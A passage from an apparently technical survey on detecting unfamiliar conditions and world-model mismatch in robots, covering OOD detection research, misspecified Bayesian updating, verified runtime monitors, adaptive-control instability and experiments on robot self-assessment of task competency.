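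The software calculates a forecast entirely from past readings and planned commands. An alarm based on the forecast alone therefore checks recent inputs, even though it concerns the future. It can respond to a loose wheel only after the looseness has affected the readings used in the forecast.

### Dynamics models as detectors of unfamiliar conditions

Some researchers use a dynamics model's prediction error as the OOD score. Danesh and Fern (2021), who called the problem out-of-distribution dynamics detection, built benchmarks from simulated control tasks and monitored a recurrent network's prediction errors. Haider and colleagues (2023) used an ensemble of probabilistic dynamics models. In this work, "distribution" covers how one state follows another as well as how a single input looks. A robot with a worn wheel in a familiar corridor is out of distribution in this sense, even though every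 camera image is ordinary.

Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, went further and scored the forecasts without waiting for the outcome. A digital twin is a software replica of a particular machine. Theirs, called ODiSAR, works as follows:

- A transformer network reads recent sensor values and commands, and forecasts a sequence of future states.
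- A small network attached to its output tries to reproduce the forecast. Training makes this accurate for normal behaviour, so a large reconstruction error suggests an abnormal forecast.
- The software repeats the forecast with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary.
- It raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is well above the average for normal data, for example by three standard deviations. The variation determines whether the alarm counts as confident or uncertain.

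Isaku and colleagues tested this on two simulated machines. One was a ferry in a professional training simulator. In each 20-minute run, wind, waves and currents grew stronger between minutes 7 and 14. The other was a robot driving between points in an office, with random noise added to its odometry (its estimate of its own motion) for 80 seconds. They compared ODiSAR with an alarm based only on the forecast error, which can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

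| | Ferry: AUROC | Ferry: F1 | Office robot: AUROC | Office robot: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODiSAR | 97.5% | 94% | 96.5% | 89% |
| Forecast error only | 95.4% | 64% | 96.6% | 84% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random scoring would give 50%. F1 depends on the chosen threshold and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal cases found.

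The AUROC figures show that ODiSAR and forecast error rank cases about equally well, and the two are level on the office robot. This supports a weaker conclusion than that of Isaku and colleagues, who say that ODiSAR outperforms forecast error. Most of the large F1 gap on the ferry probably comes from a badly placed threshold, and Isaku and colleagues say that forecast error is sensitive to this choice. More interestingly, ODiSAR did as well as forecast error even though its score is computed before the outcome and forecast error is computed after it. In both tests, though, the disturbance lasted long enough to show up in the readings used to make the forecast. None of the reported metrics measures how many seconds of warning ODiSAR gave.

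The uncertainty estimates were less useful. Most of the ferry alarms were uncertain. The office robot's forecasts were all confident, which Isaku and colleagues read as possible overconfidence. They considered testing on a physical robot but found injecting sensor or actuator noise difficult and potentially unsafe.

### Input checks that reuse a classifier

Many OOD detectors reuse a trained image classifier. Some measure how far an image's features (the classifier's internal values) are from those of the training images. Others measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measurement shows whether an input comes from a different distribution.

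Researchers trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had learned features that separate cats from trucks, but its training did not require features that separate cats from dogs. A detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Uncertainty scores fail for a different reason, which is that a network can be uncertain about a familiar photograph because it shows two objects, and may confidently classify an unfamiliar striped texture. Li and colleagues tested these scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

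More training data can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. One popular method measures uncertainty about the network's own parameters, which shrinks as the training set grows. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, detection therefore got worse as the amount of familiar training data increased.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

A density model seems better suited to the job, because it learns how probable different inputs are and needs no labels. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found a serious problem with this approach in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a network that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers.

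The score was bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers' log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher on average. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Two other types of density model had the same problem, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference.

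Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by comparing pixel values. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them, so they lie near the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest. Making any of the photographs greyer also moves its pixel values toward the centre, and this raised the likelihood, as predicted.

The surprise index has the same weakness, since it rises to 1 when the residuals are too small. In the extreme case, if a software fault copies the robot's predictions into the sensor log, every residual is zero and the index is 1, although a healthy robot with many sensors would almost never produce such readings. The all-zero outcome has the highest probability density, but the region around it contains almost no probability.

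*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing whether the likelihood is typical for the model, so a value can be too high as well as too low. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. For a Gaussian model, the log-density is −q/2 plus a constant, so the typicality test amounts to the two-sided test on q that engineers already use for Kalman filters.

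Researchers disagree about why deep generative models fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the trained models rather than a mismatch between density and typicality. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that this conclusion assumes that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the distributions overlap, because every possible image then has some density under both.

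### Density depends on how the data are expressed

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument applies even to a perfect model. A density is a probability per unit, so stretching or compressing the scale changes it. If z = f(x) is an invertible re-expression of a single number x, then

density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|.

Suppose a robot logs its speed over each 1 m drive, and the probability density is 1.0 at 0.5 m/s and 0.6 at 1 m/s. The slower drive appears more normal, so an alarm for low density would pick out the faster one. Logging the time per drive would preserve exactly the same information, but the density would be 0.25 at 2 s and 0.6 at 1 s, so the alarm would pick out the slower drive instead.

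Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable re-expression of the data can rank the points by density in almost any order. With two or more dimensions, it can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, which also defeats the typicality test.

Re-expression also affects the surprise index. The index adds up the probability of all outcomes with a lower density than the observed one. Re-expression doesn't change the probability of a fixed set of outcomes, but it can change which outcomes have a lower density. In the extreme case, it gives every outcome the same density, so the index is always 0, as it was for sequences of fair coin tosses.

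This is less of a danger for a monitor with Gaussian residuals, because changing metres to centimetres, or applying any other invertible linear transformation, leaves q unchanged. Engineers also usually have physical reasons to model a sensor's error in particular units, but no comparable reason to think that raw pixel values are the right scale for judging whether a photograph is unusual.

### Why no detector works for every novelty

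Zhang and colleagues prove that no method for detecting unfamiliar inputs can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. For any detector that raises an alarm on 5% of familiar inputs, some unfamiliar condition might produce only inputs from the other 95%. The detector would miss all of them, whereas a random alarm on 5% of inputs would catch 5%.

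A coat of clear, slippery wax could have this effect on a camera-based check if it leaves the floor looking the same. The theorem applies to tests on any kind of observation, so it covers the surprise index too. But a residual monitor also measures how far the robot travelled, so it might detect the wax.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending a 2022 conference paper) examines what a detector can learn from familiar examples alone. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the training set grows, under every permitted distribution. Guarantees of this kind can hold for all distributions in ordinary supervised learning, but not in this setting, because the training set contains no unfamiliar examples. If an unfamiliar input can look exactly like a familiar one, the best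 decision depends on how common each is after deployment, which can't be learned from the training data.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. In that case, standard fully connected networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,400 possible colour images even at 32 × 32 pixels, so the guarantee means little for a realistic training set. They also find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style, but conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by using a weaker definition of learnability.

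One option is to assume a distribution for the unfamiliar data and divide its density by that of the familiar data. This ratio does not change when the data are re-expressed. The CUSUM test uses the same kind of ratio, so it needs a distribution for the faulty robot's data.

Li and colleagues illustrate the value of this information with two normal distributions. In robot terms, suppose healthy residuals average zero and a fault shifts them upward by two standard deviations. A perfect model of the healthy robot ranks residuals by absolute size, which puts a faulty one above a healthy one in about 86% of pairs. If we know the direction of the fault, we can rank them from lowest to highest instead, which raises this to 92%.

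### Errors as the target instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should detect inputs the network gets wrong, rather than unfamiliar inputs. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, and define a network's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. A perfect monitor would reject all inputs outside the scope and no others.

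Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting a network's errors. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, in which case an out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm interrupts the robot needlessly. It may also misclassify a familiar image, which an OOD detector will accept. The boundary of "unfamiliar" is also unclear. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images in three steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the data determines the step at which the images become OOD.

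To measure the difference, the researchers paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine types of unfamiliar image, giving 27 datasets, and used two network designs. The unfamiliar images included new classes, changes such as blur, and deliberate attacks. Because the researchers knew which collection each image came from, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. It still missed errors, catching a median of less than 93% of them with new classes and a smaller share with the other types. It also rejected many correct answers, except with new classes, where the network is always wrong.

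They then compared six real monitors and found that the rankings changed with the target, so an engineer who relies on OOD benchmarks may choose the wrong monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, adopts the same error-based target. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer, partly because it is unclear which distribution to use. For a landing aircraft, the distribution could cover only the training photographs or every feasible view of a runway on approach.

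Guérin and colleagues' evidence supports their criticism of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a target, but it comes from separate images. A robot acts on a stream of related images, and many wrong labels don't affect what it does.

### From a wrong output to a failed task

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) considers the whole robot instead of one network. For example, a delivery drone is unlikely to collide with a distant bird if its network fails to detect the unfamiliar breed. Missing a nearby tree is much more dangerous, although both are detection errors. A monitor therefore has to follow the effect of an error through the planner and controls. It can also use sensors that the network does not.

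How long errors last also matters. A drone that learned to see in daylight will make errors throughout a night flight, whereas an isolated error in good light may be harmless. Most statistical methods assume that inputs are independent of one another, so they do not distinguish these cases well. A drone can also create unfamiliar conditions itself, for example by flying aggressively when its training data came from slow, cautious flights.

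Sinha and colleagues think safety is practically impossible to prove without restrictive assumptions, because engineers cannot identify everything in the environment that affects a network. They therefore want monitors and fallbacks to be designed together. For example, an alarm that makes a drone land is useful only if the drone does not land on a busy road. Their paper proposes a research agenda without experiments, and it does not settle how to measure an error's effect on the task.

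*System-Level Anomalies*, a university lecture by Bajcsy, applies regret to robots that predict human movement. Regret is the reward of the best action in hindsight minus the reward of the action the robot took. The lecture shows two predictions that are wrong by the same distance, only one of which causes a failure. Suppose a warehouse robot expects two people to stand still, but both walk 2 m, so the residuals are identical. One person steps into the robot's path, so the robot should have slowed down and its regret is high. The other is at the far end of the hall, so the best action is unchanged and the regret is zero. But the robot can calculate regret only after the event, so regret alone gives no advance warning.

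### Failures that nobody has defined

To measure errors or regret, someone must define failure or provide examples of it. Guérin and colleagues consider errors easy to count because researchers have labelled datasets. A situation nobody considered has no labels, and a reward function written without it in mind may not penalise the harm. If the warehouse robot's reward depends only on prompt arrival, spilling open tins of paint on the way adds no regret.

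Collecting examples of "anything else" is of limited help. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but was less accurate on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Failure detectors for learned manipulation policies have the same limitation when they depend on recorded failures.

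This objection applies more to testing a monitor than to building one. The monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared learned only from ordinary training data and needed no examples of failure. These monitors may well react to a situation that nobody considered, but an engineer cannot measure how often they will.

A residual check needs no list of failures either, but it responds to harmless causes just as it does to failures. The event-triggered method of Conlon and colleagues deals with this by reassessing the task after a surprise. But if a wrong world model caused the surprise, reassessing with that model will repeat the mistake.

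## Theory: when adjusting parameters is enough and when no setting fits

Parameter adaptation can repair some wrong world models, but not a structural mismatch. Suppose a robot predicts how far it will drive with the formula

distance = k × command,

where k is 1.0 on firm ground and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.05 m. On soft ground the wheels slip, so a command of 1 m moves the robot only 0.8 m. The residual of −0.2 m is four standard deviations. Once the software re-estimates k as 0.8, the residual disappears. Here, parameter adaptation is enough.

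Now the robot is back on firm ground, but someone has tied a rope from its rear to a heavy sack. When it drives forward, it drags the sack and covers 0.8 m per metre commanded. When it reverses, the rope goes slack and the robot covers the full 1.0 m. If it drives equally often in each direction, the k with the smallest squared error is 0.9.

| Commands of 1 m | Distance forward | Distance in reverse | Best k | Residual forward | Residual in reverse |
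|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft ground | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rope and sack | 0.8 m | 1.0 m | 0.9 | −0.1 m | +0.1 m |

The rope causes a structural mismatch because no single k removes both residuals. A formula with a separate k for each direction would fit perfectly, so whether a mismatch is structural depends on the model's form. The robot also has to drive in both directions to reveal the mismatch. As long as it only drives forward, k = 0.8 fits all the data and the rope looks just like soft ground.

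### Patterns in the residuals

The chi-square test detects the rope easily. Take ten drives, five in each direction, and leave out random errors to keep the arithmetic simple. Each residual is two standard deviations and adds 4 to the total, which comes to 40. Fitting k to the same drives uses up one degree of freedom and leaves nine. With a correct model, a total this high would occur less than once in 100,000 sets of ten drives. (Random errors would add about 9 on average.)

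But the software may also re-estimate the noise. If it raises the standard deviation to 0.1 m, each residual adds only 1 and the total is 10, which is unremarkable, so the alarm stops even though the mismatch remains. If the software always sets the noise to the root-mean-square size of the latest residuals, the total will equal the number of drives whatever the robot does, and the test can never raise an alarm.

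The pattern in the residuals remains after this change. All five negative residuals come from forward drives. If direction made no difference, the five negative residuals out of ten would all fall on forward drives in one of 252 cases. This figure does not depend on the noise setting.

Another common check is for patterns over time. A good model leaves "white" residuals, meaning that one residual does not help to predict the next. With ten white residuals, the correlation between successive residuals would usually stay between −0.6 and +0.6. It is about −0.9 if the robot alternates between forward and reverse, and about +0.7 if it makes five forward drives and then five in reverse. But if the robot chooses its direction at random, the residuals have no pattern over time, and only comparing them by direction will reveal the rope.

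The software therefore needs to record the condition that matters. It should not record everything, because each extra comparison, like each extra surprise index, adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Bayesian updating when every hypothesis is false

Bayesian updating multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the new observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Because of the rescaling, the least bad hypotheses gain weight even if all of them predicted poorly.

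*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the weight concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. With Gaussian errors of a fixed size, this is the least-squares value, so the robot with the rope settles on k = 0.9. Its stated uncertainty after n drives of 1 m is 0.05/√n. After 10,000 drives it will put about 95% probability on a k between 0.899 and 0.901, although it doesn't average 0.9 m in either direction. The value of k also depends on the robot's route, and settles on 0.82 if nine drives in ten are forward.

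*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts a wrong model, which more data generally do not cure, with a poor choice of starting weights, whose influence fades as data accumulate. The stated uncertainty can also be too small, even as a measure of where the best k lies. If the robot chooses its direction at random, the distances vary around 0.9 m with a standard deviation of about 0.11 m, not the 0.05 m the model assumes. A 95% interval for the best k then contains it only about 62% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that actual coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

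With only a few hypotheses, the false confidence can be extreme. Suppose the robot considers only k = 0.8 (soft ground) and k = 1.0 (firm ground), with equal starting weights. Again ignoring random errors, each forward drive with the rope multiplies the odds for 0.8 by about 3,000, and each reverse drive divides them by as much. After 51 forward drives and 50 in reverse, the robot is 99.97% sure of soft ground. Two more reverse drives make it equally sure of firm ground. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect with two equally bad distributions. If one of them is better, updating eventually finds it in this simple case. But the paper also cites a classification problem with infinitely many hypotheses in which most of the weight stays on bad ones forever.

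One remedy Jewson reviews is to raise the probability of the data to a power w below 1, so that each observation counts for less. For the robot that chooses its direction at random, w = 0.2 would give intervals of the right width, but the estimate would still be 0.9, which is wrong for every drive.

Another remedy is a score that limits the influence of extreme observations. If a robot makes nine drives of 1.0 m, then jams and covers no distance on the tenth, the least-squares k is again 0.9, while a robust score would keep k close to 1.0, which better predicts the next ordinary drive. As with gated measurements, the software should still report the jam before discounting it.

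### Estimating confidence in the whole set of hypotheses

A robot can also estimate how well its hypotheses as a whole explain the data. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, did this for a robot arm that learns a task from people. Each hypothesis θ assigns weights to features of a movement, such as the height of a cup above the table, and so gives every movement a cost. The robot assumes that

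probability of a human action ∝ exp(−β × cost under θ).

If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and if it is large, the person almost always chooses the lowest-cost action. Programmers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimated it together with θ, so a low β for every θ indicates that no hypothesis explains the person's behaviour. A low β also limits how much that behaviour can mislead the robot about θ. At β = 0, all the hypotheses make the same prediction, so the observation leaves their relative weights unchanged.

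Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses covered only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct hypothesis. When they asked people to keep it away from their own bodies, which no hypothesis covered, β was low throughout.

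The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop, so the software wrongly inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to be more common with a richer set of hypotheses, because a richer set is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that fits people's behavior.

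When a person corrects the robot during a task, the software compares their push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone turning the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but a sideways push is an inefficient way to lower a cup. The estimated β is therefore low, so the robot largely ignores the change in height.

Another 12 people tested this method against a version with a fixed β. When the robot had no hypothesis for the correction, estimating β brought the final movement significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When it had a suitable hypothesis, there was no significant difference. Estimating β kept the robot from learning something false about the height, but the robot still did not learn to hold the cup upright.

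*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) had already used β to predict where people will walk. In the model used by its small four-rotor drone, a person heads directly for a known goal. If the person turns aside, β falls and the predicted positions spread out, so the planner leaves more room. The software tracks about ten possible values of β and gradually discounts old evidence, so confidence can recover.

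The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the method with fixed confidence values of 0.05 (low) and 10 (high).

- With a known goal and a clear floor, all three methods kept a similar distance from the person.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance. Both fixed versions came closer to the person, and both took longer.
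- When people headed for a goal unknown to the robot, the distances were similar, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

These tests support adjusting confidence during operation, although the recorded people could not react to the drone. The planner aims for a collision probability of at most 1%, but it uses the risk at a route's most dangerous moment as an estimate of the risk of the whole route. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to compensate. The later *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) widens the range of actions the robot allows for when confidence is low. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to speed up the calculation.

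Lowering β has much the same effect as raising the noise setting in the rope example. If the cost is the squared error, β equals 1/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation, so raising σ from 0.05 m to 0.1 m cuts β from 200 to 50. Wider predictions help a robot keep its distance, but they also make later residuals look normal, so the software needs an alarm on β itself. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask when β is below a threshold for every hypothesis.

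### Checking whether a safety proof still applies

A mathematical proof that a robot is safe applies only to the robot's model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic for such proofs, which researchers have used for ground robots, railways and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) added a runtime monitor that tests the model's fit by checking whether any behaviour the model permits could lead from the previous measured state to the current one. If none could, the proof no longer applies and a fallback takes over.

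Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 10 litres and the controller acts at least once a second. The verified rule limits the inflow to the free space divided by the longest time between control actions. At 9.5 litres, that is 0.5 litres per second. The monitor checks that:

- the chosen flow obeyed the rule;
- no more than one second has passed;
- the new level equals the old level plus flow × time;
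- neither level is negative.

If the controller has set the flow to zero and the level still rises from 9.0 to 9.4 litres, no run of the model can produce that rise. The tank is not overflowing yet, so there may be time to act. A monitor that checked only for an overflow would react too late. In practice the check needs some tolerance, since the equation ignores small physical effects.

A theorem prover derives these conditions and proves that they are sufficient before the system runs, so the monitor only has to do simple arithmetic. Mitsch and Platzer use three kinds of monitor. A model monitor checks the latest change of state, as in the tank example, and a controller monitor checks each command before the system executes it. A prediction monitor checks whether the next state could become unsafe if the real system deviates from the model by a limited amount.

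That limit is essential because if the real system could differ from the model by any amount, no fallback could guarantee safety, and the monitor could only trigger the best available response as early as possible. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the approach to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

This kind of monitor accepts any observation that the model permits, however improbable, which can make a structural mismatch harmless. For the robot with the rope, an engineer might prove safety for every k from 0.75 to 1.05 and let k change from one drive to the next. The monitor would then accept 0.8 m forward and 1.0 m in reverse, and the proof would cover both. The drawback is that the robot would have to be cautious. With 1 m of free space ahead, it could command at most 0.95 m and might travel only 0.71 m. It could also get lost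 without an alarm, because the proof covers collisions but not the accuracy of its map position.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this caution by combining a proof with parameter adaptation. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The software begins with wide bounds on both and narrows them as it takes measurements. A "shield" overrides any command that could be unsafe within the current bounds, so the train can go faster as the bounds narrow. The statistical estimates may be wrong, so the designer limits the total probability of an unsafe outcome. In simulated tasks, learning programs with a shield never reached an unsafe state, while those without one did.

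The guarantee requires the real train to follow the formula with fixed values of θ and φ. If the brakes weakened as they heated up, new measurements of weak braking would not loosen an earlier estimate, because the software replaces a bound only with a tighter one. The shield checks commands, so the designer would need a separate model monitor to detect the change.

### When adaptation makes a system unstable

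A controller that adapts its own settings can turn a small mismatch into a loss of control. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed this with a simple simulated system. In the notation of control engineering, where s represents differentiation with respect to time, it was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

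The controller's design allowed only for the first factor, which could describe a motor that responds smoothly to voltage. The second factor is a fast extra response that doesn't affect slow movements. A slightly flexible drive shaft, for example, might cause it.

It does limit how strongly the controller can react to errors. With a constant feedback gain K and only the first factor, the system is stable for any positive K. With both factors, its behaviour depends on the polynomial

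s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K.

For positive K, the system is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458K, so K must stay below about 17. The simulations started with K at 0.65, well within the limit.

The adaptation rule multiplies the output error by measured signals and adds up the result over time. A steady vibration appears in both the error and the measurements, and the product of two waves with the same frequency generally has a non-zero average, so the running sum keeps growing and the gain drifts. In one simulation with a constant target and a small sine-wave disturbance, the output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation, but the gain kept drifting until the system became unstable.

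A monitor that waits for the error to grow would give little warning of this, so it should also track the adapted parameters. Reducing the disturbance only delays instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance, so halving the disturbance quadruples that time. They also found that the system becomes unstable faster at 16.1 radians per second, because its response lags by half a cycle and the corrections reinforce the error.

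In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström argued that this was not the whole explanation. A constant target can determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so many pairs of values fitted equally well and disturbances could push the estimates from one pair to another. He recommended test signals that are strong enough and slow enough to determine both parameters. If the signals are not informative, the controller can add its own or switch adaptation off. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". For the robot with the rope, a short drive in reverse is a useful test signal.

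Researchers in robust adaptive control also changed the adaptation rule. One method, projection, keeps the parameters within preset limits. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a version of projection is robust to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems that do not change over time and whose full state the controller can measure. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* presents a solution for the same class of systems and notes that practically useful stability margins had remained an open problem since the early 1980s. These results show that adaptation can tolerate unmodelled dynamics under certain assumptions, but an engineer still needs to know enough about the real system to check them. The danger extends beyond simulations, as an adaptive flight controller contributed to a fatal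 X-15 accident in 1967.

### What a robot can recognise as new

A robot can detect that none of its hypotheses predicts the data well, but this does not tell it what has happened, because "rope" is not a possible value of k. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) points out that tests can show that a model is wrong but can never establish that it is right. A new situation can still fit an old hypothesis, as with the robot that only drives forward and the cup that happens to avoid the laptop.

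Adding a "something else" hypothesis does not fully solve the problem, because the software needs a prediction from it to compare it with the others. Suppose it gives equal probability to every distance from 0 to 2 m. For the ten drives with the rope, the wrong model with k = 0.9 and noise of 0.05 m is still favored over this alternative by about 2,200 to 1, or typically about 15 to 1 with random errors included. The chi-square test rejects the same model with a p-value below 1 in 100,000. The two results are consistent because the wrong model predicts badly but the vague alternative predicts even worse.

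A more specific alternative, such as "distance depends on direction", would win easily, but someone has to include it or write a program that can generate it. Without that alternative, the robot can still report that it falls short when driving forward and goes too far in reverse, which may be enough for a person to look behind the robot and find the rope.

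## Experiments: robots that check an explicit model of their task

A robot that detects a mismatch still has to work out whether the mismatch will affect the task. Researchers have had robots do this during the task by simulating the rest of it again, comparing their situation with records of past runs, or collecting failures until they form a pattern.

### Simulating the task again after a surprise

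Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, introduced the event-triggered method, which they tested on a real robot a year later. It works as follows:

1. Before the task, the robot runs its world model several times from start to finish. The runs differ because the model includes random errors.
2. The robot stores the range of predicted states, such as its position, for every time step.
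3. It uses the same runs to calculate its confidence in a good outcome, and reports this to a supervisor.
4. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction for that moment. Each monitored quantity gets its own surprise index, and the lowest one counts as the model quality.
5. If the model quality is below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new confidence.

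The method has two stages because comparing is much faster than simulating. In the 2024 study, a comparison took 0.003 s on average, while a reassessment, which needed ten runs of a detailed simulator, took 46 s.

To calculate confidence, the user first sets a limit, such as arrival within 60 s. Let U be the average time by which the simulated runs beat the limit, counting late runs as zero, and let L be the average lateness, counting punctual runs as zero. The published formula is

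confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−U/L)).

This can't be quite right. U and L are never negative, so the formula never gives less than 0.5, but Conlon and colleagues report confidence close to zero. They also describe the ratio as running from negative to positive infinity, which is true of its logarithm. They probably meant to use ln(U/L), in which case the formula simplifies to

confidence = U/(U + L).

Suppose eight of ten simulated drives take 50 s and two take 80 s. U is 8 s, L is 4 s and the confidence is 0.67. If the two late drives take 140 s instead, L rises to 16 s and the confidence falls to 0.33, although 80% of the drives still arrive on time, so the score is not the probability of success. The supervisor's display shows 0.33 as "bad confidence", which a supervisor could easily take to mean that the robot will probably be late.

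Ten simulated drives are also a small sample. If a hazard ruins one drive in ten, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten will include it.

### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

In the 2023 experiments, a simulated robot delivered supplies to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust disturbed its movements. The robot could see both within ten squares, and its monitor compared the number of craters and dust zones in view with the number its map predicted. If the surprise index of either count fell below 0.05, this version of the robot reassessed all three goals and headed for the best one without needing a supervisor.

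Conlon and colleagues compared the event-triggered robot with one that assessed the goals only at the start and one that chose a goal at random, with 100 deliveries per condition. When the map stayed correct, the two robots that assessed the goals did equally well, and both completed significantly more deliveries than the random one. When the obstacles moved at step 10, the event-triggered robot completed significantly more than either of the others. In a separate test with one goal, its confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them.

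The 2024 study used a small wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, and a simulated copy of it. Conlon and colleagues ran 20 episodes per condition and averaged model quality over each drive.

| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the world model includes | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground that the world model lacks | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path that the world model lacks | 0.08 | 0.26 |

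The simulated rough ground halved the robot's speed and added random errors to it. The real robot's course used sandbags as the rough ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle. All the differences within each column were significant (p < 0.001). The comparison between the two kinds of rough-ground run is convincing, because the ground was the same and only the model's information differed. The experiments had no matching condition in which the model had information about the obstacle.

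The values of 0.88 and 0.91 are suspiciously high. Under a correct model, a surprise index averages 0.5, and the lowest of several cannot average more than that. The uncertainty in these models' predictions must have been too large. One likely reason is the 1 m minimum that Conlon and colleagues set for the standard deviation of each predicted position when they compared thresholds. At a standard deviation of 1 m, an index of 0.88 corresponds to an error of only 15 cm. The robot has to be almost 2 m from its predicted position before the index falls below 0.05, which is a long way in a test area of 4 m by 10 m.

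The researchers tried seven thresholds from 0 to 1 in simulation. Higher thresholds caused more reassessments, which increased the computing time (correlation 0.86) and reduced the error in the reported confidence (correlation −0.75). They measured this error against the confidence the robot would have reported if it had reassessed at every step. The result therefore shows how much accuracy the robot loses by reassessing less often, but not whether robots that reported high confidence arrived on time.

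### When the new forecast repeats the mistake

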